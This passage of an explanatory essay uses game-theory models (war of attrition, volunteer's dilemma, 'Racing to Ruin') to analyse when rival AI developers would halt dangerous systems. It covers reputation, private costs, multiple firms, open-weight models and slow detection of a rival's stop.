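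A is the weaker company here, meaning it needs a higher halting rate from its rival before it is willing to wait. Myatt calls the random equilibrium "quirky" because the stronger player leaves sooner. He cites earlier theorists who found this troubling and thought the weaker player should concede at once.

### When each company's costs are private

Economists have mostly tried to fix the problem by dropping the assumption that rivals know each other's payoffs. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms in a market that may not be worth staying in. Each knows its own cost of staying but not its rival's. As in the model of the missile crisis, the longer a firm's rival holds out, the tougher the firm thinks the rival is.

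The two-rival model can be adapted in the same way. Suppose each company still gets 10 by outlasting the other, but its payoff for halting first is equally likely to be any value from 4 to 8, and only that company knows its own figure. A company that would get 8 by halting first risks 0.16 a month by waiting, and gains 2 if its rival halts, so it waits only if the rival has at least an 8% chance of halting in the coming month. A company that would get 4 risks 0.08 a month to gain 6, so it needs only a 1.3% chance. If both companies follow the same rule for choosing a date, the one with the higher payoff for halting first (L) halts first.

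On the first day, each company knows only that the other's L lies between 4 and 8. A company with an L of 8 halts immediately. If neither has halted after five months, each can rule out an L above 7 for its rival. A company with an L of 6 holds out for 16 months. By then, the chance that its rival will halt in the next month has fallen to 3%, which is too low to justify the risk of waiting.

| Months without a halt | Contests still going | Highest L still possible | Halting rate of each | Chance of disaster from then on |
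|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 | 8% | 19% |
| 5 | 51% | 7 | 4.7% | 24% |
| 16 | 18% | 6 | 3% | 29% |
| 45 | 3% | 5 | 2% | 36% |

Overall, disaster comes first 19% of the time, compared with 25% when both companies are known to have an L of 6. The companies that keep the most by halting do so early, and the one that halts is always the one that loses less by halting. The companies run the 19% risk because they find out which one that is only by waiting to see who halts. They can't avoid the risk by telling each other their L, because each would gain by claiming a lower L than it has.

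*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses this mechanism to explain why countries put off reforms that everyone agrees they need. In France after the First World War, the parties accepted that the budget deficit had to be closed but disagreed about who should pay. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes and Socialists wanted a levy on capital, so both opposed it, and eighteen months of inaction followed while inflation rose sharply. The programme that finally worked, introduced by Raymond Poincaré in 1926, was much like one he had introduced in 1924.

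In Alesina and Drazen's model, the group that concedes pays more than half of the new taxes, and neither group knows how much the other suffers from inflation while they wait. The group that suffers most concedes first. The longer neither concedes, the less each believes the other is suffering, so a group may accept terms it rejected earlier even though neither the terms nor its own suffering has changed. If the groups would split the taxes equally, neither waits. A more uneven split lengthens the delay, as does a wider gap between F and L.

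Takahashi (2013) fitted a version of Fudenberg and Tirole's war-of-attrition model to data on American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was spreading, to measure how much competition and incomplete information delayed their closure.

Private information doesn't settle which rival halts first. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that there is a continuum of equilibria even when both sides' valuations are private. In one example, each player's waiting time is a fixed multiple of the square of how much it values the prize. One player's multiple can be any positive number, provided the other's is its reciprocal. If both sides expect the first player to wait four times as long as in the symmetric equilibrium, the second waits a quarter as long, even if the two value the prize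 equally. The orderly sorting in the table is the special case in which neither company expects the other to halt sooner than it would itself at the same valuation. Alesina and Drazen mention equilibria in which one group concedes immediately, but set them aside because they wanted to show that delay was possible.

They also say that if everyone knew which group had the higher costs, that group would give way at once. But A and B know each other's payoffs, and it is also an equilibrium for each of them to wait a random length of time. The claim therefore holds only if something else rules out that equilibrium.

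### A small chance that a rival will never halt

Reputation can give a reason to expect one rival to halt first. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989) add the possibility that each player is following an "irrational" strategy. For some choices of that strategy, only one equilibrium remains, in which the weaker player (for example, the more impatient one) concedes immediately.

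In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) explain the mechanism using two people who have to divide a sum of money. There is a small probability that each is obstinate, insisting on a fixed share and never accepting less. An ordinary player can pretend to be obstinate, and the pretence becomes more believable the longer it lasts.

To see what this does to companies A and B, suppose that each has a 1% chance of being a committed holdout, a company that will never halt whatever its rival does. The argument has four steps:

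- While both are waiting, B must still halt at 3% a month and A at 1%, or one of them would not be willing to wait.
- Only ordinary companies halt, so each month without a halt makes it more likely that the rival is a holdout. At 3% a month, the ordinary versions of B would all have halted after 154 months. At 1% a month, the ordinary versions of A would take 461 months.
- Both must run out at the same time. If A were certain at month 154 that B was a holdout, an ordinary A would halt immediately. B, seeing this coming, would not halt just before then, which contradicts the steady 3%.
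- The only way to make the dates match is for A to halt on the first day with a high enough probability. Here that probability is 95%.

The odd prediction is now reversed, because A, the weaker company, almost always halts at once. The chance of disaster falls from a third to about 1.5%. Surprisingly, the effect is stronger when holdouts are rarer. A halts on the first day 78% of the time if each company has a 10% chance of being a holdout, and 99% of the time if that chance is 0.1%. When holdouts are rare, both companies take longer to build a reputation, so the difference in how fast they build one matters more.

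Between companies with equal payoffs, the one with the stronger reputation for holding out has the advantage. If A and B both had payoffs of 6 and 10, and the chance of being a holdout were 1% for A and 2% for B, A would halt on the first day half the time. A company could therefore gain a good deal by seeming slightly more fanatical than its rival. If their chances of being holdouts were also equal, neither would halt on the first day, and the 25% risk from the symmetric game would remain.

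Myatt's model combines reputation with private information, so each player knows its own valuation of the prize but only the range from which its rival's comes. The player perceived as weaker almost always leaves at the start, even if it values the prize more than its opponent does. Perceived strength depends on how likely a player is to have a very high valuation, because only such a player could believably threaten a very long fight. A player with a lower average valuation can therefore be the stronger one if others are less sure about its valuation. The published version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), likewise concludes that greater uncertainty about a player tends to strengthen that player.

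A company might doubt this argument, because in the example both companies must agree on the chance that each is a holdout, and A must halt today because of what would happen in thirteen years. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also object that explaining behaviour by "crazy" players abandons a core principle of game theory, which studies rational actors. But a holdout can be rational. Myatt notes that Fudenberg and Tirole assume some firms could stay profitable for ever even with a competitor in the market. A company whose monthly income from running its system exceeds its expected loss from the risk is in the same position. A company might also decide to halt but be unable to, for instance because copies of its system are running on computers it doesn't control.

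Myatt also found that the weaker player leaves quickly but not instantly if the chance of a holdout is more than tiny, and that nearly equal players still fight. He concludes that the war of attrition can't by itself explain why concessions take so long. Long delays do happen, as in France, so perhaps rivals are often nearly equal or disagree about which of them is weaker. If A and B each think the other is weaker, each expects the other to give way at any moment, and they can wait a long time before either changes its mind.

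Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory and found that ordinary players did imitate the obstinate ones.

### Other income, and states against firms

Another source of income makes a company the weaker side only if the disaster would destroy that income too. Suppose a company has other businesses worth 6 that a disaster would wipe out. Its payoffs become 12 for halting first and 16 for outlasting its rival, and its payoff for disaster stays at 0. It is now willing to wait only if its rival halts at a rate of at least 6% a month, instead of 3%, so it is the weaker side. If the other businesses would survive, they add 6 to every payoff, including the one for disaster, and the rate it needs stays at 3%.

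The richer company has the advantage if running the system loses money. Suppose a start-up will run out of cash in 18 months and its rival knows this. A rival with payoffs of 6 and 10 would wait up to about 25 months for a halt it was sure would come, so it would outlast the start-up. Holding out would only expose the start-up to 18 months of risk, so it does better to halt at once.

A state running its own AI programme against a private company has to consider harm to its whole population. If a disaster did damage worth 100 to other people and the state counted all of it, then with payoffs of 6 and 10 it would need its rival to halt at a rate of 53% a month to justify continuing. It would halt before a company that counted none of the damage. The state might still hold out if it expected a large military advantage from being the last one running, since this would raise its F. A government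 can also order a company within its borders to halt, but not one abroad.

Secrecy also matters if Myatt is right that uncertainty about a player makes it stronger. Rivals of a secretive state laboratory have to allow for the possibility that it is extremely determined. A company that publishes the conditions under which it would stop, as Amodei did for Anthropic in his November essay, shows its rivals that it is not a committed holdout. Such a statement makes Anthropic more likely to give way in a reputational contest, but would do no harm in an assurance game.

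### Should the laggard halt first?

A company that is behind can be weaker or stronger than the leader, depending on what it would gain if the leader halted. Suppose the leader's payoff is 5 if it halts first and 10 if the laggard does, and that it needs a 2% monthly chance of the laggard halting to make continuing worthwhile. If the laggard has little hope of catching up even after the leader halts, its payoffs might be 5 and 6. It would then need a 10% monthly chance of the leader halting, and would be much weaker than the leader. If the leader's halt would give the laggard the lead, the laggard's payoffs might be 3 and 12. It would then need only a 0.7% monthly chance, and would be stronger than the leader.

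Some people who worry about losing control of AI argue that a laggard with no hope of winning should "pause from behind", meaning halt first and prove to the leader that it has done so. They picture a race to a finish line, where the danger depends on how carefully the leader covers the last stretch. If the laggard halts, the leader has less reason to hurry and can use some of its lead to work on safety.

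Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's system causes a disaster with a probability of 30% if the leader rushes and 10% if it slows down. A disaster is worth 0 to both rivals. Otherwise, the winner gets 10 and the loser 5. While the laggard is running, a leader that slows down has an even chance of being overtaken, so slowing down is worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 to the leader. Rushing is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the leader rushes. Once the laggard has halted, slowing down is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the leader slows down. Halting therefore raises the laggard's payoff from 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, even though it loses either way.

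In a game of chicken, a halt encourages the rival to keep running. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* implies that a laggard's halt alone makes nobody safer, which is why the leader's response matters.

The argument works only if the laggard is almost sure to lose. In the example, it does better to keep running if its chance of winning a rushed race is above about 29%. Races are hard to predict, and a company only a few months behind could catch up with some luck. Losing must also be nearly as bad for a laggard that has built its own system as for one that has halted. If progress is gradual and the second-best system is still valuable, for example as a defence against the best one, the laggard gives up a good deal by halting.

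The laggard must also prefer a safe victory by the leader to a disaster. A state that thinks its enemy's victory would be worse than losing control of AI would do better to keep racing, and might even want the risk to be higher. The leader has to be able to see that the laggard has halted, and its lead must be long enough that it could slow down and still respond if the laggard started again. Finally, the leader has to be willing to use months of its lead to lower the risk, because the laggard's halt achieves nothing if the leader keeps up its pace.

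Persuading a laggard that it meets these conditions is also hard. A leader would like its rival to give up whether or not the race is lost, so the laggard has good reason to distrust claims that it can't win. Only evidence that is hard to fake is likely to convince it. The leader could supply such evidence by pulling further ahead, but in this model racing harder makes disaster more likely.

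## What if there are several rivals, or one halt is not enough?

With two rivals, the wait ends when one company halts. With more rivals, each company can hope that one of the others will halt, and a single halt may leave much of the danger in place.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the one-shot version, each company decides once, without seeing what the others choose. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied a group of any size that needs only one volunteer. He linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists Darley and Latané had used to explain why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

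Let N be the number of companies and q the chance that each one runs. A company that halts gets 6. A company that runs gets 0 if all N − 1 others run too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), and 10 otherwise. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, halting and running are worth the same, so 10 × (1 − q^(N−1)) = 6, and q^(N−1) = 0.4. This 0.4 is the cost of volunteering, c = F − L = 4, divided by the benefit, F = 10. All N companies run with probability q^N, so

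chance that nobody halts = (c/F)^(N/(N−1))

The chance that nobody halts is 16% with two companies, as in chicken, 25% with three and 36% with ten, and it approaches 40% as the group grows. Whatever the group's size, a company is indifferent between halting and running only if there is a 40% chance that all the others run. Nobody halts if the company then runs too, and its own probability of running rises from 40% in a group of two to 90% in a group of ten and approaches 100% in larger groups.

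*Let George Do It* points out that large groups do often find volunteers. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments mostly confirm that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, but they typically don't find that larger groups fail more often to get a volunteer.

The game also has an equilibrium for each company in which that company halts and the others run. Without some way to coordinate, the group can't easily pick one. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, examined whether differences between the players would help them choose. In the mixed equilibrium, these differences have a perverse effect, much as they do between two unequal rivals who wait at random. Suppose three companies each get 10 if another halts, and halting costs one of them 3 and the other two 4. The company with the lower cost halts with probability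 27%, and each of the others with probability 45%. Diekmann's example is a drowning person watched by three bystanders, only one of whom can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, each of the two who can't swim is more likely to jump in than the one who can.

Diekmann thought it far more realistic that everyone would expect the swimmer to go. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria also selects the equilibrium in which the player who loses least by volunteering does so. Among AI developers, this would be the company that loses least by halting. But bystanders can usually see who is able to swim, whereas companies may not know how much their rivals would lose.

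### Waiting in a larger group

Players who can't observe each other either volunteer at once or never do, according to *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. If they can, each chooses how long to wait for someone else to act. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) models this wait among otherwise identical players who each know only their own cost of acting. Jeroen Weesie added timing to the volunteer's dilemma itself in 1993.

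In the earlier example, companies have known payoffs of 6 and 10 and face a 2% monthly risk of disaster. If one halt still ends the danger, a company is willing to wait, as in the two-company case, only if there is a 3% chance each month that someone else halts. A single rival must account for the whole 3%, but two rivals need only a 1.5% chance each, and nine need only a third of 1% each. With N companies, the halting rate of the whole group is therefore 3% × N/(N − 1), which falls as the group grows.

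| Companies | Group's halting rate per month | Mean wait | Chance that disaster comes first | Chance that nobody halts in the one-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 12.5 months | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 15 months | 31% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.75% | 17 months | 35% | 32% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 19 months | 37.5% | 36% |
| Very many | 3% | 20 months | 40% | 40% |

In every row, each company expects a payoff of 6, the same as it would get by halting on the first day. But larger groups lose more in total. If one company halted at once, a group of three would get 26 between them instead of 18, and a group of ten would get 96 instead of 60.

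Adding a third company raises the chance of disaster by about 6 percentage points, and adding the next seven raises it by only about 7 more in total. The risk λ cancels out here too, so the chance would be the same if each new company brought its own dangerous system and raised λ, as long as one halt still ended the danger. That assumption becomes less plausible as the number of systems grows.

The effect of group size also depends on whether the companies know each other's payoffs. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023), each player privately knows how much they value the public good (something that benefits everyone once one player provides it). Waiting hurts the players because they discount the future. A steady risk of losing everything affects payoffs in the same way, so the results carry over if λ replaces the discount rate.

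Suppose that ending the danger is worth anything from 0 to 10 to each company, with every value equally likely, and that halting costs 4. Companies with a value below 4 never halt. By Li's formula, there is a 40% chance that disaster comes before any company halts, whether there are two companies or ten. Adding a company makes it more likely that somebody has a high value and halts early, but each company also waits longer because one more rival might halt instead. These two effects cancel exactly when values are evenly spread, but Li finds that either can be larger under other distributions.

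Li shows that in a very large group, the loss from waiting depends only on the highest value that any player might have. Bliss and Nalebuff had found that when players differ in cost instead, the loss in such a group depends only on the lowest cost that any player might have. If that lowest cost is zero, the loss disappears as the group grows. Many AI developers might then be safer than two, because they are more likely to include one that can halt at almost no cost. But a company that can do that probably doesn't run a system that matters much, so its halt might not end the danger.

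Li also finds that unequal players do not all enter the contest together. At first, perhaps only two have any chance of acting. The others hold back, even if they have the highest value possible for them, because one of the two is likely enough to act soon. As time passes and nobody acts, it becomes clear that the two are not among the most eager, so the chance of either acting soon falls and the others join one by one. At most one player may act at the very first instant, since if two were about to, each would rather wait a moment for the other.

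If others believe a player cares more about the public good, that player provides it sooner, even if it actually values the good no more than they do. The others expect it to act, so they wait longer, which gives it less reason to wait for them. By this reasoning, a company with a reputation for worrying about AI disasters would find its rivals slower to halt.

### When several companies must halt

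Some dangers end only when several companies have stopped. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) models a contest that continues until a set number of firms have given up, and finds that the outcome depends on what happens to the firms that give up early.

*Wars of Attrition* (Levin 2004), a set of lecture notes originally by Bulow, uses a faculty meeting to illustrate a contest in which several players must give in. The chair won't end the meeting until five professors have agreed to sit on a tedious committee. With ten professors, five will escape. Each privately knows how much escaping is worth to them, and those who value it least give in first.

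If people may leave the room as soon as they volunteer, four of the ten volunteer immediately, because anyone who can tell that they won't escape serving has no reason to sit through the meeting. The six who remain then wait to see who will take the last place on the committee, and this is the only real wait. The same happens in a market that can't support all its firms, because a firm that closes stops losing money.

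If the volunteers have to stay until the meeting ends, each professor decides at the start when to give in and keeps to that time, however many others have given in. Shortly before her time comes, a professor who plans to give in early can see that she won't escape volunteering, because several colleagues would have to give in before her within the next minute. From then on, she only wants the meeting to be short. Giving in a little earlier wouldn't shorten it, because the meeting ends only when the fifth volunteer speaks and the others keep to their own times, so she has no reason to change hers. Klemperer and Bulow give the example of an industry choosing a technical standard, where every firm loses money until the industry settles on one, including firms that have given up on their own proposals.

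When rivals share the risk of disaster, a company that halts early faces the same danger as before until enough others have halted.

Suppose there are three companies and the 2% monthly risk continues until two have halted. After the first halt, the remaining two are in the two-rival game, which is worth 6 to each and ends in disaster a quarter of the time. The company that halted gets 6 only if there is no disaster, so its position is worth 4.5. Before the first halt, a company that waits a month therefore loses an expected 0.09 (2% of 4.5), but its position rises by 1.5, from 4.5 to 6, if one of the other two halts. It is indifferent between halting and waiting when the other two halt at a combined rate of 6% a month, or 3% each. The remaining two also halt at 3% each after the first halt.

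The same reasoning works for any number of companies. If m of them can keep running once the danger has ended, then

halting rate of each company = λL/(m(F − L))

from the first day until the last halt that is needed. As in Klemperer and Bulow's standard-setting case, the rate depends neither on how many halts are needed nor on how many have already happened. One company's halt brings the end closer but gives the others no reason to hurry.

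Disaster comes before the second halt 39% of the time, compared with 31% if one of the three could end the danger alone. In a field of ten, the difference is much larger:

| Halts needed among ten companies | Companies that can keep running | Monthly halting rate of each | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.33% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 9 | 1 | 3% | 69% |

The chance is higher when five must halt than when nine must, because each company is slower to halt when it is more likely to be among those that keep running. When nine must halt, a company that halts on the first day can expect a payoff of only about 2, because it remains at risk until the other eight halt.

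If the companies don't know each other's payoffs, they should halt as the professors do, starting with the one that loses least by halting. The first to halt are probably not the companies whose halts would do the most for safety.

Real companies lie somewhere between the two kinds of meeting, because a halt ends their running costs but not their exposure to disaster. Levin works out a case in which a player who gives up keeps losing at half the rate. Three players compete for one prize, whose value to each lies between 0 and 1, and each loses 1 per unit of time while competing. On average, the first gives up after 1/24 of a unit of time and the second a quarter of a unit later. If the first to give up kept losing at the full rate, it would take twice as long to do so. A company that is mainly losing money would therefore halt early, but one that mainly fears a rival's system would gain little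 by halting first.

These results apply when rivals don't coordinate their waiting, but other equilibria exist. Levin describes five players with known values competing for two prizes. All five choose at random when to give up. Once one does, two more follow immediately because everyone already expects a particular pair to win in that case. One AI developer's halt could similarly set off others if the companies shared an expectation about who would halt next, perhaps from an earlier agreement.

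### When one halt removes part of the risk

So far the danger has lasted in full until enough companies halted and then vanished. It is more likely that each halt removes some of it. Suppose that the risk of disaster is λ a year while everyone runs and falls to μ if one company halts. That company earns b a year while everyone runs (its whole income, this time) and l a year after halting. It discounts future income at a rate r. Income of l a year is then worth l/(r + μ) today, because each future year counts for less both by being later and by being less certain to arrive. Running for ever, if nobody else halts, is worth b/(r + λ). Halting first is better only if

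l/b > (r + μ)/(r + λ)

With a discount rate of 5% and a risk of 20% a year, one halt that lowers the risk to 5% is worthwhile only if the company keeps more than 10/25, or 40%, of its income. If one halt lowers the risk only to 15%, the company must keep more than 80%. A less patient company, with a discount rate of 20%, must keep more than 62.5% in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

A company that fails this test would keep running its system even if it were certain that no rival would ever halt, so it isn't waiting for one to. To its rivals, it looks like a committed holdout. A company that passes may still prefer to wait, since it might do better if a rival halted instead.

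If several companies run equally dangerous systems whose risks add up to 20% a year, the share of income that each must keep after halting rises with the number of companies. With two companies, one halt halves the risk and the required share is 60%. It rises to 80% with four companies and 92% with ten, and few companies could keep that much of their income after switching off a main product.

A joint halt is much easier to justify. If all four companies stopped and the risk fell to zero, each would come out ahead by keeping more than 5/25, or 20%, of its income. If each would keep 60%, all four would prefer a joint halt to running for ever, but none would halt alone. Once three have halted, the last company's choice depends on what happens to their customers. If its income stays the same, it would halt, because its own system is the only danger left and it needs to keep only more than 5/10,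 or 50%, of its income. The companies are then in an assurance game. If it takes over the others' customers and its income doubles, halting would leave it with only 30% of its new income, so it would go on running.

The four companies would be in a waiting game if, for example, each kept 85% of its income after halting and the last one running doubled its income. Halting first would be worth 4.25 years of present income and running for ever would be worth 4, so a company should halt if it expects no one else to. But once the other three have halted, the last company gets 20 years of present income by running and 17 by halting.

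### Several laboratories and open-weight models

More than two laboratories work at the frontier of AI, and their systems do not add equal amounts of danger. If only the leader's level counts, as in *Racing to Ruin*, a laggard's μ equals λ, and halting is worthwhile for it only if it loses no income. The leader's halt lowers the risk only to the level that the second-best system creates. That is a much larger reduction when the leader is far ahead. When several laboratories are within a few months of one another, the leader gives up its lead for a small and perhaps brief reduction in danger.

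Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. The developer of an open-weight model can stop work on the next version but can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Halting may therefore cost the developer income without removing much of the danger from the existing model.

Open-weight models also limit what the other laboratories can achieve by halting. Suppose that, of the 20% annual risk, 12 percentage points come from open-weight models already in circulation and 2 from each of four laboratories. If one laboratory halts, the risk falls to 18%, and halting is worthwhile only if the laboratory keeps more than 92% of its income. If all four halt, the risk is still 12%, and each must keep more than 68% of its income, compared with 20% when the laboratories were the only source of risk. The share of the risk that comes from open-weight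 models is disputed, and it may be small if only the most advanced systems could cause a disaster that reaches everyone.

The kind of halt also matters. A laboratory that only pauses training loses little income at first, so it might meet a threshold of 80% or 90%, though the pause may also leave μ close to λ. Its income would fall over several years if its rivals kept improving their models and its customers left, so the test should use the share of income it keeps in the long run.

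## What if a halt is hard to see or a rival may never follow?

In the waiting games so far, every company learned of a rival's halt immediately. But AI developers do much of their work out of sight, so a company that stops may wait months before its rivals notice, and it can't be sure that they will then stop too. Fudenberg and Koh study both problems in *Racing to Ruin*, the closest formal model of a standoff between AI developers.

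### Two firms and one frontier

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is final because a firm that has given up its teams and infrastructure may find them too expensive to rebuild. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm that has stopped still earns from what it has built, although a rival that keeps developing can reduce those earnings. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Its hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

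The model doesn't describe a company that switches off a system already in use, because the danger comes from development. In addition, one firm's halt lowers the risk only if the other firm follows.

The paper's main numerical example leaves the unit of time open, but its figures can be read as yearly rates. Future profits lose value at 10% a year (r). A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year (α), and its rival's development lowers it at 25% a year (β). The hazard rate λ is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months. For a firm that earns 1 a year today, expected future profits are then:

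| What the two firms do | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| It develops for ever, the other stops now | 1.67 |
| Both develop for ever | 1.18 |
| It stops now, the other develops for ever | 0.74 |

These payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game, but a lower hazard rate would change the game. If λ were 0.45, a firm whose rival had stopped would expect 20 from developing alone, twice what it would get by stopping too. Both firms would still prefer a joint stop (10) to a joint race (3.3), so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival would not make either of them stop. The results on waiting apply when the hazard rate is above α.

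### When each firm sees the other stop

The hazard rate may start low and grow as the technology advances. In that case, the firms race for a while before either has reason to stop.

A firm keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh measure that gain for a firm level with its rival, assuming the rival's technology stays frozen from then on. The ceiling, τR, is the point at which the gain has fallen to the hazard rate. The assumption is optimistic because a rival that kept developing would take away part of the gain, so a firm that would stop even under this assumption has no reason to go further.

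If each firm immediately sees whether the other has stopped, development never passes the ceiling in equilibrium. The proof works backwards from the last firm still developing. If one firm has already stopped when the other reaches the ceiling, the stopped firm's technology is frozen. The remaining firm would then risk more than it would gain by developing further, so it stops.

If both firms are still developing at the ceiling, each knows that the other would see it stop and, as the last firm left, would stop immediately. A firm therefore loses no ground by stopping, and doing so ends the danger. A firm that continues gets at most what it would get if its rival stood still, which at the ceiling is less than it gets by stopping, so both stop. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it stop and face the same choice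 with one fewer competitor.

In the two-rival model, a company that outlasted its rival could keep running its system safely and collect 10 instead of 6. At the ceiling, though, the payoffs for stopping first and second are equal, because the second company wants to stop as soon as the first does. Neither company gains by outlasting the other, so there is no long standoff.

The firms stop either together at the ceiling or one after the other below it. They don't stop together below the ceiling because a firm that expected its rival to stop would gain by developing alone for a little longer. Stopping early can benefit the first firm when market shares depend heavily on who is ahead. The second firm gains less from extending its lead once it holds most of the market, so the first firm's early stop leads it to stop sooner.

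The race can be dangerous even without a standoff. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. Development raises a firm's profit at 80% a year when the two are level, and the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The ceiling comes after about 3.5 years, and the chance that disaster has happened by then is 78%. A firm whose rival had never started developing would stop after about 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of disaster. The difference is the effect of competition when both firms see everything.

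### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. News of the stop arrives at a rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news proves that the rival has stopped, but not when. Without news, a firm can't be sure whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

To see what the delay does, take the example with a constant hazard rate of 1 a year. The ceiling there is at the very start, so with perfect observation both firms would stop at once. With a delay, a firm must compare two values. The race value is what it gets if both develop for ever:

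race value = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18

The stop value is what it gets by stopping now against a rival that keeps developing until it hears the news. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses in two ways. Its profits shrink at 25% a year as the rival pulls ahead, and the disaster can still happen. When the news arrives, the rival stops and safe profits begin. If the news never came, the stop value would be 0.74. If it came instantly, it would be 10. In between,

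stop value = 0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + r + λ + β)

The two values are equal when ω reaches a threshold:

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β)

With these numbers, ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of fifteen years before a firm notices that its rival has stopped. If the average lag is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, because the other would notice too late, and disaster is certain in the long run. There are also equilibria in which both stop. If the average lag is shorter, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium of this example.

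At the threshold lag of fifteen years, the chance that the news arrives before a disaster is only one in sixteen. That is enough because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. The firms need faster news when the race is less deadly. At λ = 0.51, just above α, racing for ever is an equilibrium if the average lag exceeds about five years. The firms also need faster news if development brings a larger gain or if they are more impatient. Slower news is enough when competition is stronger, because a rival's progress hurts a firm for ever in a race but only during the lag if the firm stops.

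Developers would probably learn of a rival's stop within five years, so in this example slow news alone is unlikely to keep them racing for ever. But it does bring back the war of attrition, because each developer does better if the other stops first. With an average lag of a month, a developer whose rival has just stopped gets 9.60 by waiting for confirmation, compared with 9.06 for stopping first. With an average lag of a week, the figures are 9.90 and 9.77.

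The prize for outlasting the rival is therefore small when news of a halt travels fast, but the loss from a joint delay stays the same. Every week in which both keep developing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.14, about as much as the whole prize when the average lag is a week. A firm will hold out only if it expects its rival to stop within about the length of the lag. In the two-rival model, the prize was two-thirds of the first-halt payoff and the average wait was a year.

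Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. When detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an average of at most order 1/ω in any equilibrium. The bound is loose for realistic lags. With the example's figures, it applies only when the average lag is below about 20 days, and at a lag of one day it allows an overshoot of about two weeks. At a hazard rate of 1 a year, a two-week overshoot carries a 4% risk of disaster.

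### When the rival may never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops. The results depend on the odds that a firm is rational, ℓ = p/(1 − p).

When one halt was enough to end the danger, a small chance that a rival would never halt helped decide which firm halted. Here one halt is not enough, so a firm that stops against such a rival gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it could have had by racing, a loss of 0.44.

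Two firms that are both rational can still stop in two ways. They may stop together at a moment that both expect. Each is then tempted to keep developing until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Otherwise one firm may stop first and count on the other to follow when the news arrives. Both ways need enough trust to outweigh the possible loss of 0.44, but the required odds differ, and they divide trust into three zones:

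- At low trust, no rational firm ever stops. Every equilibrium is a race for ever, and disaster is certain in the long run.
- At medium trust, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop together, and it is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to stop. Neither firm would stop first, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- At high trust, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would do better to stop first. The chance that two rational firms race to disaster is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ̄ is the lowest odds at which stopping first pays.

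The last formula has a square because the race goes on for ever only if both firms hold out. If a rational rival would hold out for ever with a probability above ℓ̄/ℓ, the firm facing it would be sure to stop. The rival would be likely enough to be rational and still developing that a first stop would probably lead it to stop too. So if the race can go on for ever, each firm's probability of holding out is at most ℓ̄/ℓ, and the probability that both do is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)². With an average lag of a month, ℓ̄ is about 0.055. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the bound is 0.3%.

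But the bound covers only races between two rational firms. If each firm is as likely to be a holdout as to be rational, there is a three in four chance that at least one is a holdout, and then disaster is certain in the long run whatever the other does. To bring the total chance of disaster below 10%, each firm would need at least a 95% chance of being rational. In this model, rational firms are willing to stop when trust is high, but safety also requires that the trust be justified.

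### Why faster detection can make things worse

Faster news of a halt helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it works against a joint stop, because a firm that secretly carries on can soon find out whether the other has stopped, and so risks little by waiting.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with prior odds of 0.09, so each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Once ω rises above about 0.43, an average lag of 28 months, the firms can no longer sustain a joint stop. Stopping first doesn't become worthwhile until ω reaches about 1.79, a lag of nearly seven months. Between these speeds, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. The table gives the value of each plan at three speeds.

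| Average lag | Stop together | Expect a joint stop, but carry on until confirmed | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

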